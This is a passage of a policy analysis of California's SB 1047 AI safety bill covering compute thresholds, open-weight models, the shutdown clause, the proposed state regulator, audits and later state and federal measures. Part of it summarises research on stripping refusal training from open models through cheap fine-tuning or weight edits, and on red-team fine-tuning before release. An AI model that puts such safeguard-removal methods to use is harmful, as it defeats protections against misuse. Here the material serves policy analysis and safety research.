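Harm also counted if the original covered model had "materially enabled" it, and the state would have had a good argument that the model had done so, because the terrorist could not have made the copy without the original. The developer had to explain in its safety protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications. The bill defined these to include fine-tuning and removing safeguards, and set no minimum cost for them. The legislature told courts to interpret the act liberally. A judge would probably have held that the original developer still had to take reasonable care against cheap fine-tuning.

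Supporters assumed the bill worked this way. Mowshowitz wrote that fine-tuned models costing less than $10 million were the original developer's responsibility, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* described a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model. Neither that summary nor Calvin's overview mentions the gap. Inside Global Tech, a law blog, noted that a fine-tuned derivative had to involve more than $10 million of computing, but it wrote that the fine-tuning also had to use at least 3×10^25 operations, when the definition made that figure a maximum.

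The gap looks like a drafting mistake. The legislature wanted to protect people who fine-tune models cheaply, but they were already protected because they weren't developers. Adding the $10 million minimum to the definition of a derivative only made the original developer's responsibility less clear.

### Does computing power measure danger?

Training compute is a better guide to a model's abilities than Midha suggested. He compared it to the steel in a car, from which a buyer learns very little about what the car can do. Epoch AI can estimate a language model's training compute from its scores on standard tests. When it checked the method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That error is small because training runs differ in compute by factors of thousands, so compute gives a reasonable first guess at what a model can do.

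A compute threshold becomes a worse guess at a model's danger as methods improve. The Assembly committee predicted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm, or that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25. By mid-2025, that threshold would have covered all 33 models on Epoch's list, compared with two under SB 1047's threshold.

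The best evidence against the bill's threshold came from China. A commenter on the LessWrong post *How To Update if Pre-Training is Dead* estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two capable Chinese models of 2025, each took about 3×10^24 operations for their main training. That is about a thirtieth of SB 1047's threshold and would cost about $4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI (2026) describes Chinese open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 as closing in on American models released months before. If an American model had been dangerous enough to need precautions, a Chinese model of similar ability would soon have needed them too, but SB 1047 would not have required them for a model trained with so little compute.

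Better data has produced similar results. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than xAI's Grok 4, performs comparably on several tests because its developers carefully selected and cleaned its training data.

Distillation further weakens the link between compute and ability. A developer has a strong model answer many questions, then trains a smaller model on the answers, which gives it some of the stronger model's abilities without repeating the expensive training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six small models trained on R1's output. Under SB 1047, a distilled model would not normally have been a derivative, because it is not a copy. A developer would have had to consider in its protocol whether its model could help someone create another covered model, but most distilled models would have cost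 too little to count as one.

Developers have also changed how they use compute. Most training compute used to go into pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of text. In 2024 and 2025, developers found that they could improve a model more cheaply by training it afterwards to reason through problems step by step. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* finds that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February.

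Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* gives a practical reason for this. According to Josh You of Epoch AI, a training run of 10^27 operations, the size GPT-5 would have reached if the earlier trend had continued, would have used around half of OpenAI's chips for three months. The company also needed those chips for experiments and to run its products. The article, like Epoch, predicts that very large training runs will return as companies build more data centres, but Josh You does not expect another pretraining run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

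SB 1047 might not have covered GPT-5. Epoch roughly estimates that GPT-4.5 used 6.4×10^25 operations in training, below the bill's threshold of 10^26, and GPT-5 used less. But typical errors in such estimates are large enough that GPT-4.5 may have exceeded the threshold. The threshold also excluded computing used after training, though a reasoning model can solve harder problems if it has more time to work on each one.

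Outsiders now have trouble checking which models exceed a threshold. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters, the amount of data or the length of training for several of their largest models. As of September 2026, the largest training run known to Epoch AI was still Grok 4's, at about 5×10^26 operations. Grok 4 was released in July 2025, and developers have probably trained larger models since then without saying so.

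The critics were right that compute and cost are poor measures of danger, a point Newsom also made about smaller models in his veto message. But the thresholds were useful for deciding which companies should test first. New abilities have usually appeared in the most expensive models and reached cheaper ones some months later. Testing the expensive models would therefore have given some warning, but it would not have made developers of cheaper models act on it. The obvious remedy was to regulate cheaper models too, which would have burdened the startups a16z wanted to protect.

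### What later laws kept

California's SB 53 kept the threshold of 10^26 operations but dropped the $100 million training-cost threshold. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This addresses the coalition's complaint about the later rival, since falling computing costs no longer exempt a model. A startup with little revenue avoids the heaviest duties however much it spends on training. SB 53 also counts the computing used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on an earlier model, so teaching a model to reason brings it closer to the threshold.

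The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used both of SB 1047's training thresholds. It also covered models distilled from a covered model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Later amendments replaced the act's spending test for developers with California's $500 million revenue test.

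## Open-weight models and the shutdown requirement

Once a model crossed SB 1047's thresholds, its developer had much the same duties whether it kept the weights on its own servers or published them. Open-source developers feared that this would end the publication of large models. The bill required developers to be able to shut a model down, but they cannot shut down copies that other people have made. It also required them to take precautions against what other people might turn the model into.

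Critics often combined the two complaints. In April 2024, the California Chamber of Commerce objected in a single sentence that developers had to build in "full shutdown capabilities" and might be liable for uses they could not control (CalChamber 2024). The complaints need different answers because the legislature eventually fixed the shutdown clause but kept most of the duties concerning modified copies.

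### The kill switch

The February version of SB 1047 defined "full shutdown" as stopping a covered model, including all its copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody, control or possession "of a person". It defined a person as almost any individual or private organization. Read literally, this required a developer to be able to stop a copy on a stranger's laptop, unless the developer had made a positive safety determination.

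The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, objected to a spring version of this clause in *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047*. The statement mentions both the limited duty exemption and the "similar performance" test, which were in the bill together only between 16 April and 5 June. The group pointed out that a developer loses control of a model once a third party downloads it, and asked legislators to work out how a shutdown could apply to open source before requiring one. The request was fair because the bill did not explain this at the time.

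The California Legislature's 5 June text of SB 1047 limited the shutdown duty to computers held by the original developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. It also excluded any copy released under a licence that the developer neither granted at its discretion nor negotiated separately. Open-source licences meet this condition, since anyone who accepts the terms may use the model. Zvi Mowshowitz thought the exemption had always been intended, but that it was now "impossible to miss". He added that it defeated the purpose of the clause, because a shutdown would matter most for a model that nobody can switch off.

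Two weeks later, the legislature again made the exception easy to miss. The 20 June amendments replaced the definition with a list of three things to be stopped, which were the training of a covered model, "a covered model", and all covered model derivatives "controlled by a developer". The condition about control applied only to the derivatives. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which proposed this wording, nevertheless assured the open-source community that it could "rest easy", because developers would have to shut down only models they controlled.

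In its August letter, Andreessen Horowitz told Wiener that he was wrong to say the shutdown duty covered only models within the developer's control, because the text put that limit on derivatives and not on covered models. The firm described the July wording accurately but overlooked the bill's definition of a derivative, which included "an unmodified copy of a covered model." A copy on a stranger's computer was therefore a derivative that the developer did not control. A court would probably have read the clause to exempt such copies, since the alternative was to demand something impossible, but a lawyer advising an open-weight developer in July could not have promised that reading.

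Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, had also criticized the shutdown clause. Wiener told her in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), dated 11 August, that the bill was "clear" that a developer had no duty to shut down a model after open-sourcing it. The bill did not make this clear until the version of 22 August, which the California Legislature reproduces beside the enrolled text. That version added "controlled by a developer" after "a covered model". After this change, the claim that SB 1047 would ban open models by requiring a kill switch had no basis in the bill.

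THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), published on 19 August, still quoted the AI Alliance's spring statement, including its complaint about a performance test that the legislature had dropped in June.

Andreessen Horowitz made two more arguments against the clause, but neither was convincing. It wrote that every developer would need a kill switch because nobody can know before training whether a model will be covered. But coverage depended on the amount of computing and its market price, which a company would estimate when budgeting for months of training on tens of thousands of chips. The firm also compared kill switches to encryption backdoors, which hackers can exploit. But a company can stop a model on its own servers by blocking access or turning off the machines, without hiding any code in the model. The comparison would fit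 a switch built into a downloadable file, but the final text did not require one.

The enrolled bill, the version the California Legislature sent to the governor, left one indirect way to stop a copy of a model that someone else controlled. It required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down any machines a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing to train a covered model. A large company running an open model on a rented cluster could therefore have lost its machines, but not a researcher with a few chips. The bill did not specify when an operator had to use this power.

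### Why safeguards come off

The second complaint was harder to answer because of how developers make models safe. A model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, including knowledge its developer doesn't want it to share. The developer then teaches it to refuse dangerous requests by training it on examples of refusals. This mostly leaves the knowledge in place, so a little more training on examples of compliance can undo the refusals.

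Removing an open model's safety training costs very little. In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (2023), Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish did it to what was then Meta's largest open model with one chip and less than $200. On two standard tests, the altered model refused only about 1 percent of harmful requests. The next year, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues disabled refusals without retraining. They identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanied refusals in 13 open models and edited the weights to erase it. The models largely stopped refusing and otherwise worked much as before.

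A company that sells access to a model can also scan requests and answers with separate software, ban suspicious customers and repair weaknesses after discovering them. It cannot apply these defences to copies that people download and run themselves.

### What developers owed for copies they had given away

The enrolled text ended some of a developer's duties where its control ended, but not others.

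| Duty | Did it extend to modified copies outside the developer's control? |
|---|---|
| Be able to shut the model down | No |
| Protect against theft, misuse and unsafe modification | No |
| Report safety incidents within 72 hours | No |
| Test for the dangers of later modifications | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to put safeguards in place | Yes |
| Take reasonable care to make harms traceable to the model | Yes, "to the extent reasonably possible" |
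| Withhold the model if the risk is unreasonable | Yes |

In *California’s proposed AI safety law puts developers at risk*, Andrew Ng misstated one of the bill's requirements. He quoted the duty to prevent unsafe modifications of "the covered model and all covered model derivatives", followed by an ellipsis. In both the June and the enrolled texts, the next words limit the duty to derivatives "controlled by the developer". Without them, a developer seems to have to stop anyone from tampering with its model. Context Fund's *Analysis of the 7/3 Revision of SB 1047* likewise warned that a requirement to prevent downstream modifications would make large open models hard to develop or use in California.

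The remaining duties were still substantial. Developers had to test for the risks of later modifications, so the developer of an open model had to consider what the model could do after someone removed its refusals. Showing that the finished model refused to give a weapon recipe was not enough.

The AI Alliance had called a similar test in the spring version of the bill nearly impossible to pass, because fine-tuning "could introduce almost anything to the model". Fine-tuning can do that in principle, but someone who teaches a model to make a pathogen must already have the instructions. A tester can assess more narrowly how much easier the published model makes the task. The enrolled version required only reasonable care in evaluating the risk, which a developer could take without anticipating every use.

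Traceability would have been difficult for a different reason. A company that runs its own model can keep records of what the model produced and for whom. The developer of an open model might hide a statistical signature in its output or a fingerprint in its weights, but a user who controls the weights can often remove such marks. A court would have had to accept modest efforts as all that was reasonably possible. Ng said he would welcome standard watermarks and fingerprints for AI-generated content.

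### Ball's "purgatory"

Dean Ball concluded in *SB 1047 is Amended* that the August text remained "a kind of purgatory for open models". He meant that the bill would make it challenging, and perhaps impossible, to publish the most advanced models of the future, not that it would ban open models immediately. He also accused the bill's supporters of not being candid about this.

One of Ball's reasons was the annual statement to the Attorney General, in which a developer had to assess how likely its safety protocol was to fail. An honest open-weight developer would have had to write that strangers could remove its safeguards. Ball called this a mandatory letter declaring open models less secure than closed ones, and expected opponents of open models to use it against them. The statement would have been true, and Ball acknowledged that anyone could defeat an open model's protections. But it would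 have put the developer in a difficult position after a disaster, because the state would have held its signed admission that the safeguards could fail. The developer also could not have used its licence to pass the liability on to users.

Ball's complaint that the bill ignored trade-offs between safety and usefulness also concerned open models, whose developers have to build any lasting protection into the weights.

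Mowshowitz defended the duties in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, arguing that if any fine-tuning at all ended the original developer's responsibility, open-weight developers would never be responsible for anything. A company could add safeguards that it knew were trivial to undo, publish the weights and blame whoever undid them. This was his main disagreement with Ball, who thought open publication had been so good for software that the state needed strong evidence before burdening it. Mowshowitz thought that a developer who knows the safeguards will be removed should judge the model as if they were already gone.

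### Who wanted changes and who wanted the bill dead

The open-source groups did not all want the same thing. In a letter of 8 August, Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) supported the goal of responsible AI, praised CalCompute, and offered to work with Wiener on improvements, but they wanted "significant changes" to the bill's basic structure. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, and EleutherAI is a nonprofit research group that trains and publishes models. The three organizations made four requests and did not mention the shutdown clause, though they were well placed to know whether it threatened open models.

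They asked the legislature to define "reasonable assurance", reconsider the duty to specify tests showing that derivatives were safe, limit the state's power over the thresholds, and broaden the definition of an open-source model. That definition covered only models that people could freely modify and redistribute. It arguably left out Meta's Llama, whose licence forbids some uses and requires the largest technology companies to ask permission.

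The August amendments met some of these requests. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and removed the definition of open source from the bill. A developer no longer had to specify in advance the tests and results that would prove its model safe. It only had to specify a testing procedure that took reasonable care. But that procedure still had to cover derivatives.

The letter also compared open models to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. The bill concerned only catastrophes, so it would not have held anyone responsible for a ransom note. The comparison better supports the point that the developer of a general-purpose tool cannot know how people use it without spying on them.

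The AI Alliance opposed the bill outright but listed three changes it would want if the bill survived. It asked for a limited duty exemption that open-source developers could obtain, an end to duties over models that developers did not control, and explicit exceptions for open source. The legislature removed the exemption instead of fixing it. It ended the shutdown and incident-reporting duties for models outside a developer's control but kept the safeguard and testing duties, and it never added a general exception for open models.

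Ng wanted the bill defeated and urged his readers to speak out against it. Besides her objections about open source, Lofgren complained, according to Wiener's reply, that the bill focused on hypothetical dangers while neglecting misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, and that it relied on safety standards that did not yet exist. Within days she joined seven other California Democrats in Congress in telling Newsom they would support a veto if the bill passed in its existing form.

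Wiener told Lofgren that he had made several substantial changes at the request of the open-source community. Two of them were in the 5 June text, which narrowed the shutdown duty and treated a fine-tuned model as independent if the fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the original computing. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, the threshold was 2.5×10^25. The legislature soon replaced the percentage with a fixed figure. The bill was also to create an advisory committee on open-source AI and give a member of the open-source community a seat on the Board of Frontier Models.

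Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill contained no protections for open source. It noted that the committee could only issue guidelines and advice, and that the tax credits Wiener had mentioned would need a separate law. The firm was right on both points, but wrong to say there were no protections. The fine-tuning rule mattered a good deal to companies like Meta because it ended their responsibility for a model that someone else had largely rebuilt.

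### Which open models would the bill have covered?

The enrolled text would have covered none of 2024's well-known open models. The largest, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was released that July. Meta reported that training it took 3.8×10^25 operations, a little over a third of the bill's threshold of 10^26, and about 31 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, that would have cost about $62 million, which was also below the bill's cost threshold. The AI Alliance acknowledged that no openly available model had reached 10^26 operations, but it feared that the bill would "freeze open-source AI development at the 2024 level".

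Open models then improved greatly while using less computing. DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2, the 2025 Chinese models discussed earlier, each used about a thirtieth of the threshold. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, its first open-weight language model since 2019, and reported about 2.1 million chip-hours of training. That is roughly 3×10^24 operations, or $4 million of computing at $2 an hour. Meta's figures for Llama 4 Maverick, from April 2025, imply about 2×10^24 operations, far fewer than for its 2024 model. One reason is that all four models use only a small part of their parameters to produce each word, which greatly reduces the computing needed for training.

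SB 1047 would have imposed no duties on the developers of these four models, so the AI Alliance's fear of a freeze looks mistaken for the version that passed. The fear was more reasonable when the group expressed it, because the bill's spring versions included a performance test that some of the best open models of 2025 would probably have met at a small fraction of the cost.

Every version of the bill would have covered a company that published a model on the scale of xAI's Grok-3. Its effect on open models therefore depended on how many companies would spend more than $100 million on computing for one model and then give the weights away.

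### How heavy the burden would have become

OpenAI's release of gpt-oss shows how a developer can test for later modification. Before publishing the weights, the company tried to make the model as dangerous as possible through further training, and Eric Wallace and colleagues described the results in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it to solve security challenges as an agent. The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that the company had judged to be below its "high" risk level in both fields. Compared with existing open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology.

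This testing is close to what SB 1047's protocol would have required, and OpenAI did it voluntarily for a model far below the bill's threshold. It was feasible for a large laboratory, but it took specialists and computing power that a university group would struggle to match. However, no university group was likely to train a covered model.

The burden would have been heavier if the test had come out badly. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic keeps its weights private, so it could rely on filters and on security against theft. An open-weight developer with a similar result could not have relied on either. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months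 on average. That estimate measures general ability rather than usefulness for making weapons, but the gap is short enough that developers of leading open models could expect to face the same concern about weapons soon after their closed competitors did.

Whether developers could then publish model weights would depend on safeguards that survive tampering. In August 2024, while the legislature was still amending the bill, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues) introduced a training method meant to withstand hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. By December, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Xiangyu Qi and colleagues) had shown that small changes to the attack could defeat such defences. It also warned that tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

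A later approach worked better. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed dangerous knowledge from a model's training data instead of teaching the model to withhold it. Their paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), came partly from EleutherAI, one of the three groups that had asked Wiener for changes. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove material useful for biological weapons. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of such material, more than ten times what earlier methods could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities from the filtering, which partly answers Ball's complaint about trade-offs. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt or through a search tool, and they were far smaller than the models SB 1047 covered.

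The bill would still have been irrelevant to most open-source developers in 2026. A company publishing a model above the thresholds would have faced only some expensive testing if the results were reassuring. If they were worrying, the release ban would probably have kept the weights private until somebody found a safeguard that worked. Ball was right about the bill's direction, but that counts against the bill only if such a model ought to be public, and Ball himself allowed that models might one day become too dangerous to release openly.

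The bill's exclusion for publicly available information had an odd consequence that neither side seems to have discussed. The exclusion applied to information from any source "other than a covered model or covered model derivative", which included cheap open models below the thresholds. If DeepSeek's next model could explain how to do something dangerous, a covered American model that gave the same explanation might no longer have counted as causing a critical harm. As uncovered open models improved, the bill would have required less of covered models, but only for what they said, because the exclusion did not extend to what a model did on its own.

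## The proposed state regulator and the audits

Until August 2024, SB 1047 would have created a state office, the Frontier Model Division, to supervise the developers of covered models. Dean Ball put the division first among his objections to the bill, calling it a "political economy nightmare" in *SB 1047 is Amended*. The legislature had by then removed the office from the bill and divided up its duties, but Ball thought it survived "in all but name".

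### What the Division could do

The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the Division's duties in April. The Division would review developers' annual certificates, advise the Attorney General on possible violations, publish incident reports with the names removed, and accredit private organisations to check whether developers followed its standards. It would also run confidential meetings where developers could compare safety methods without breaking antitrust law, draft model jury instructions, and appoint a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI.

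The Division's strongest power was to issue guidance. Developers would have had to follow all "covered guidance", which included any relevant guidance the Division published, as well as federal guidance, outside standards and industry best practice. The law would have bound companies to documents that nobody had written yet. Wiener defended the open-ended definition by arguing that the field was changing too fast for a fixed list, but the committee thought the wording was arguably too vague.

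The 20 June amendments took away this power and added two others. Developers now only had to "consider" the Division's guidance. But from 2027 the Division could reset the compute thresholds, and from 2028 a developer would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the Division before releasing a covered model. The California Assembly's privacy committee, which proposed these changes, acknowledged that they let the Division decide both whom the law covered and how strictly to enforce it. The committee therefore put a five-member Board of Frontier Models above the Division. The June text also let the Division charge fees, including one for each certificate a developer submitted.

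### Staff, fees and the search for work

Ball expected the Division to hire people who knew too little about AI. He also expected it to face pressure from lawyers, teachers, doctors and public employees, who have political influence and whose work AI might disrupt.

Ball thought the regulator would not stay within its original limits. At first, a teachers' union that disliked AI tutors could hardly have used the regulator against them, because it would have had to argue that they risked mass casualties. But in *The Political Economy of AI Regulation*, Ball asked readers to imagine working at a new agency whose only job was to police catastrophic risks from AI models. If dangerous models were rare, the staff would have a reason to look for other work, and could gradually start regulating how people used AI. Zvi Mowshowitz noted in his guide that the economist Tyler Cowen had given a similar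 warning.

This is a reasonable account of how agencies behave, but the bill limited what the Division could do by itself. Its guidance had to concern critical harms, and its regulations could change only the compute thresholds. It would have needed a new law to regulate AI tutors. The more likely danger was that a Division with too little work would ask the legislature for more power, using its expertise and the reports it had collected to make its case.

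The fees gave the Division another possible reason to expand, because an office that charges for each certificate has an interest in more companies submitting them. The June text limited fees to the reasonable cost of running the programme and put the money in a fund that the Division could spend only with the legislature's approval. The Division could not have made a profit, but a larger workload would still have justified a larger budget. It also could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which limited how many companies it could add.

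That threshold also gave the Division a reason to inspect companies' books, since developers estimated their own training costs, but the bill gave it no power to demand them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic risks and supported the bill, had suggested in the spring either letting the Division audit developers itself or requiring outside audits. The legislature chose to require outside audits.

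The Division could only refer suspected violations to the Attorney General, but ITIF's *California’s Bill to Regulate Frontier AI Models Undercuts More Sensible Federal Efforts* (February 2024) called it a "new enforcement authority."

### Did the Division survive?

In a neutral summary from September 2024, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) described the Division as part of earlier drafts. The table compares the Division's powers in the 20 June text with the arrangements in the enrolled text.

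| Function | 20 June text | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Receive protocols, compliance statements and incident reports | Division | Attorney General |
| Issue safety guidance, which developers must "consider" | Division | Government Operations Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Reset the compute thresholds by binding regulation | Division | Agency, with the Board's approval |
| Control the quality of audits | Division accredits auditors | Agency writes binding audit rules, with the Board's approval; no accreditation |
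| Charge fees | Division | Nobody |
| Advise on AI emergencies | Division and an advisory committee | Nobody |
| Draft model jury instructions | Division | Nobody |
| Sue developers | Attorney General | Attorney General |

Ball was right that the most important powers survived. The state could still decide how much computing power brought a model under the law, set rules for audits and publish guidance on safety. He was less accurate in saying that the Board now handled most of the Division's functions, because the Board could only approve or reject what the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, had written.

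The enrolled text no longer provided for a specialised office with its own fees. This weakens Ball's argument about bureaucratic growth, which depends on employees who have one job and too little to do, because the Government Operations Agency had plenty of other work. Somebody would still have had to revise the thresholds, audit rules and guidance every year, and the governor could appoint an executive officer to run the Board. The Board might therefore have acquired a small permanent staff, but the phrase "in all but name" was still an exaggeration.

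The amendments partly answered Ball's complaint about expertise. The enlarged nine-member Board had to include specialists in AI safety, in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, and in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also had to include two academics who worked on AI, one member from the AI industry and one from the open-source community. Ball thought the need for a weapons expert showed that the job belonged to the federal government. That is a fair point about which government should regulate AI, but it is hard to reconcile with his complaint that California's regulator would lack experts.

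His fear of political pressure is better founded. The enrolled text barred Board members from taking instructions from anyone and from having a financial interest in a company the Board regulated. But it also let whoever had appointed a member dismiss that member at any time. The governor would have appointed five of the nine members, so a governor who disliked the Board's decisions could have removed a majority, although the Senate would have had to confirm the replacements.

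### Guidance that developers had to "consider"

Ball predicted that the state's guidance would become "de facto rules", whatever its legal status. Zvi Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that it was not mandatory. A developer could read the guidance, decide another method was better and use that instead.

But Ball's prediction was probably right in practice. The enrolled text required the agency's advice to include "more specific components of, or requirements under" the developers' duties. After a disaster, the Attorney General could have shown a jury the state's official advice and asked why the company had ignored it. Courts often treat such advice as evidence of what a careful company would do, so most lawyers would have told their clients to follow it unless they had a good reason not to, and to write the reason down.

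This does not clearly count against the bill. Critics also complained that nobody could tell what "reasonable care" meant for an AI developer, and the agency's guidance was the bill's main way of clarifying the term before a court ruled on it. That guidance also had to be consistent with federal guidance from the US AI Safety Institute and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which limited California's freedom to set its own standards.

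The thresholds and audit rules were binding on developers and auditors. A company covered by a revised threshold could not exempt itself by showing that it had considered the matter carefully.

### What the Attorney General would have received

Moving the reports to the Attorney General also worried Ball, who feared that the law might force developers to disclose federal secrets illegally. Ball pointed out that developers sometimes test models for weapons risks with the federal government, that some of this work may be classified, and that the Attorney General could ask to see a company's unredacted safety protocol. The enrolled bill addressed at least part of this problem, since it did not apply where federal law overrode it or where its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract. Neither clause mentioned classified information, and a sentence doing so would have been clearer.

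A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's guide imagined Governor Newsom seeing a political image made with xAI's Grok and asking the Attorney General to shut Grok down. An offensive image is not a critical harm, so it would not have given the state a case. But since any breach of the bill could lead to an injunction, a hostile official might have looked for a missed deadline or an incomplete protocol. A judge would probably not have shut down a popular product over such a breach, but the company would still have had to pay lawyers to defend it.

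### The annual audits

The bill would have required each developer to hire an outside auditor every year and let the auditor see unredacted documents. The auditor would have to report on what the developer had done to comply, where it had fallen short, and whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had enough authority to do their jobs. The Attorney General would receive the redacted report and could ask for the full text.

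The auditor would have assessed whether the company complied with the law, not whether its model was safe. A bad report would not by itself have blocked a release, whereas the lack of a certificate would have done so under the June plan.

The final bill required audits from January 2026 but gave the agency until January 2027 to write the rules for them. In the first year, auditors would have had to follow "best practices for auditors", but the field had hardly any. An auditor can readily check whether a company ran the tests its protocol required, but judging whether those were the right tests is much harder. The bill required some of that judgement because developers had a duty to take reasonable care.

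Ball accepted that audits might be a good idea in the long run, but he wanted the federal government to oversee the new market for audits. *What Comes After SB 1047?*, which he published the day after the veto, proposed breaking the bill into smaller parts and listed audits of frontier models among the ideas worth discussing separately.

### Checking the customers of computing clusters

In the same essay, Ball complained that the bill's customer checks for data centres had "barely warranted discussion". He took this as a sign that SB 1047 was meant to do too much at once.

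The bill's rules for operators of large computing clusters resembled those that make banks identify their customers. When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the computing for. The operator also had to assess whether the customer intended to train one, and repeat the checks each time the customer used that much computing again. It had to log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines, keep records of its checks for seven years and give them to the Attorney General on request. A first violation carried a fine of up to $50,000, and fines for a series of related violations could reach $10 million. Wiener said the rules were meant to keep criminals and hostile governments from misusing rented computing.

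These rules would have applied to very few companies in 2024. A cluster needed about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, measured at their top speed, to be covered. Cloud companies also normally know a good deal about customers who spend tens of millions of dollars, and the US Commerce Department had already proposed identity checks on foreign customers. This probably explains why few people objected.

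A libertarian might still have been expected to object to the customer checks, since they would have made private companies keep records on their customers for the government, without requiring the Attorney General to get a warrant. The bill also failed to specify the period over which to count a customer's computing, so a company that ran a popular chatbot for long enough might have triggered the checks without ever training a model. The bill did let operators collect a company's contact details instead of an individual's, which reduced the threat to privacy.

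### Regulators and audits in later state laws

Ball's argument implies that even a modest state regulator would eventually grow. California has not tested this, because SB 53 created no new AI regulator. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) presents the bill as following from a working group that Newsom convened after the veto. Under SB 53, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version required audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement before passing the bill.

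New York's RAISE Act, as amended, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers and report on them every year. This office is closer to the Frontier Model Division than anything in SB 1047's final text. It also makes a department that mainly supervises banks and insurers responsible for AI safety, the kind of arrangement that worried Ball. The act doesn't take effect until January 2027, so it is too early to know whether the office will lack expertise or try to expand.

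Illinois revived the audits with SB 315, signed in July 2026, which requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require them. Critics who feared that one state's rules would encourage others to go further can cite SB 315, but it is not an example of a regulator enlarging its own powers, because elected legislators passed it.

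California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, proposed a system that many free-market critics would find easier to accept. State-approved private organisations would certify AI developers who volunteered, and certified developers would receive some protection in lawsuits. The state would still have needed expertise, but to judge the certifying organisations rather than the developers.

### Federal approval in 2026

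In 2026 the federal government introduced the licensing that critics had feared from California, under a president who had promised to keep government out of the industry's way. In April, Anthropic announced that a new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at hacking. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. According to *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, a newsletter article from July, the order directed security agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. It also called for a framework under which developers could volunteer to give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before release and to help choose the "trusted partners" who would get it early. The order expressly denied creating a licensing requirement.

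Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos and another advanced model, Fable. The department allowed both models back on 1 July. In late June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for what the news site Axios called a "green light" to launch it broadly. CNBC then reported, in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), that officials were deciding which companies could use new models first. A White House official told CNBC that the government did not approve releases. The administration finished its framework in August but did not publish it.

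Adam Conner of the left-leaning Center for American Progress argued in the center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps together amounted to licensing. In *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for Lawfare, he pointed out that the public did not know which models the framework covered. Free-market writers largely agreed. The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank, warned that a government that controls a company's access to revenue can demand concessions, including over what a model may say. Ball wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get approval.

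These events support one part of the case against SB 1047, that a government can make a voluntary scheme compulsory if it has another way to hurt companies that refuse. OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so it had good reason to agree to the government's request. California's guidance could have worked in a similar way, since the Attorney General could still have sued a company that declined to follow it.

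But the federal system did not grow out of a safety law like SB 1047. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in June that the president could not lawfully require permits for AI models without authority from Congress, and that the order did not claim to do so. The administration instead used export controls, which Congress had not written for this purpose. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after the model was public. SB 1047's final text did not require state approval for a release. To stop one, the Attorney General would have had to persuade a judge that the developer was breaking a published law.

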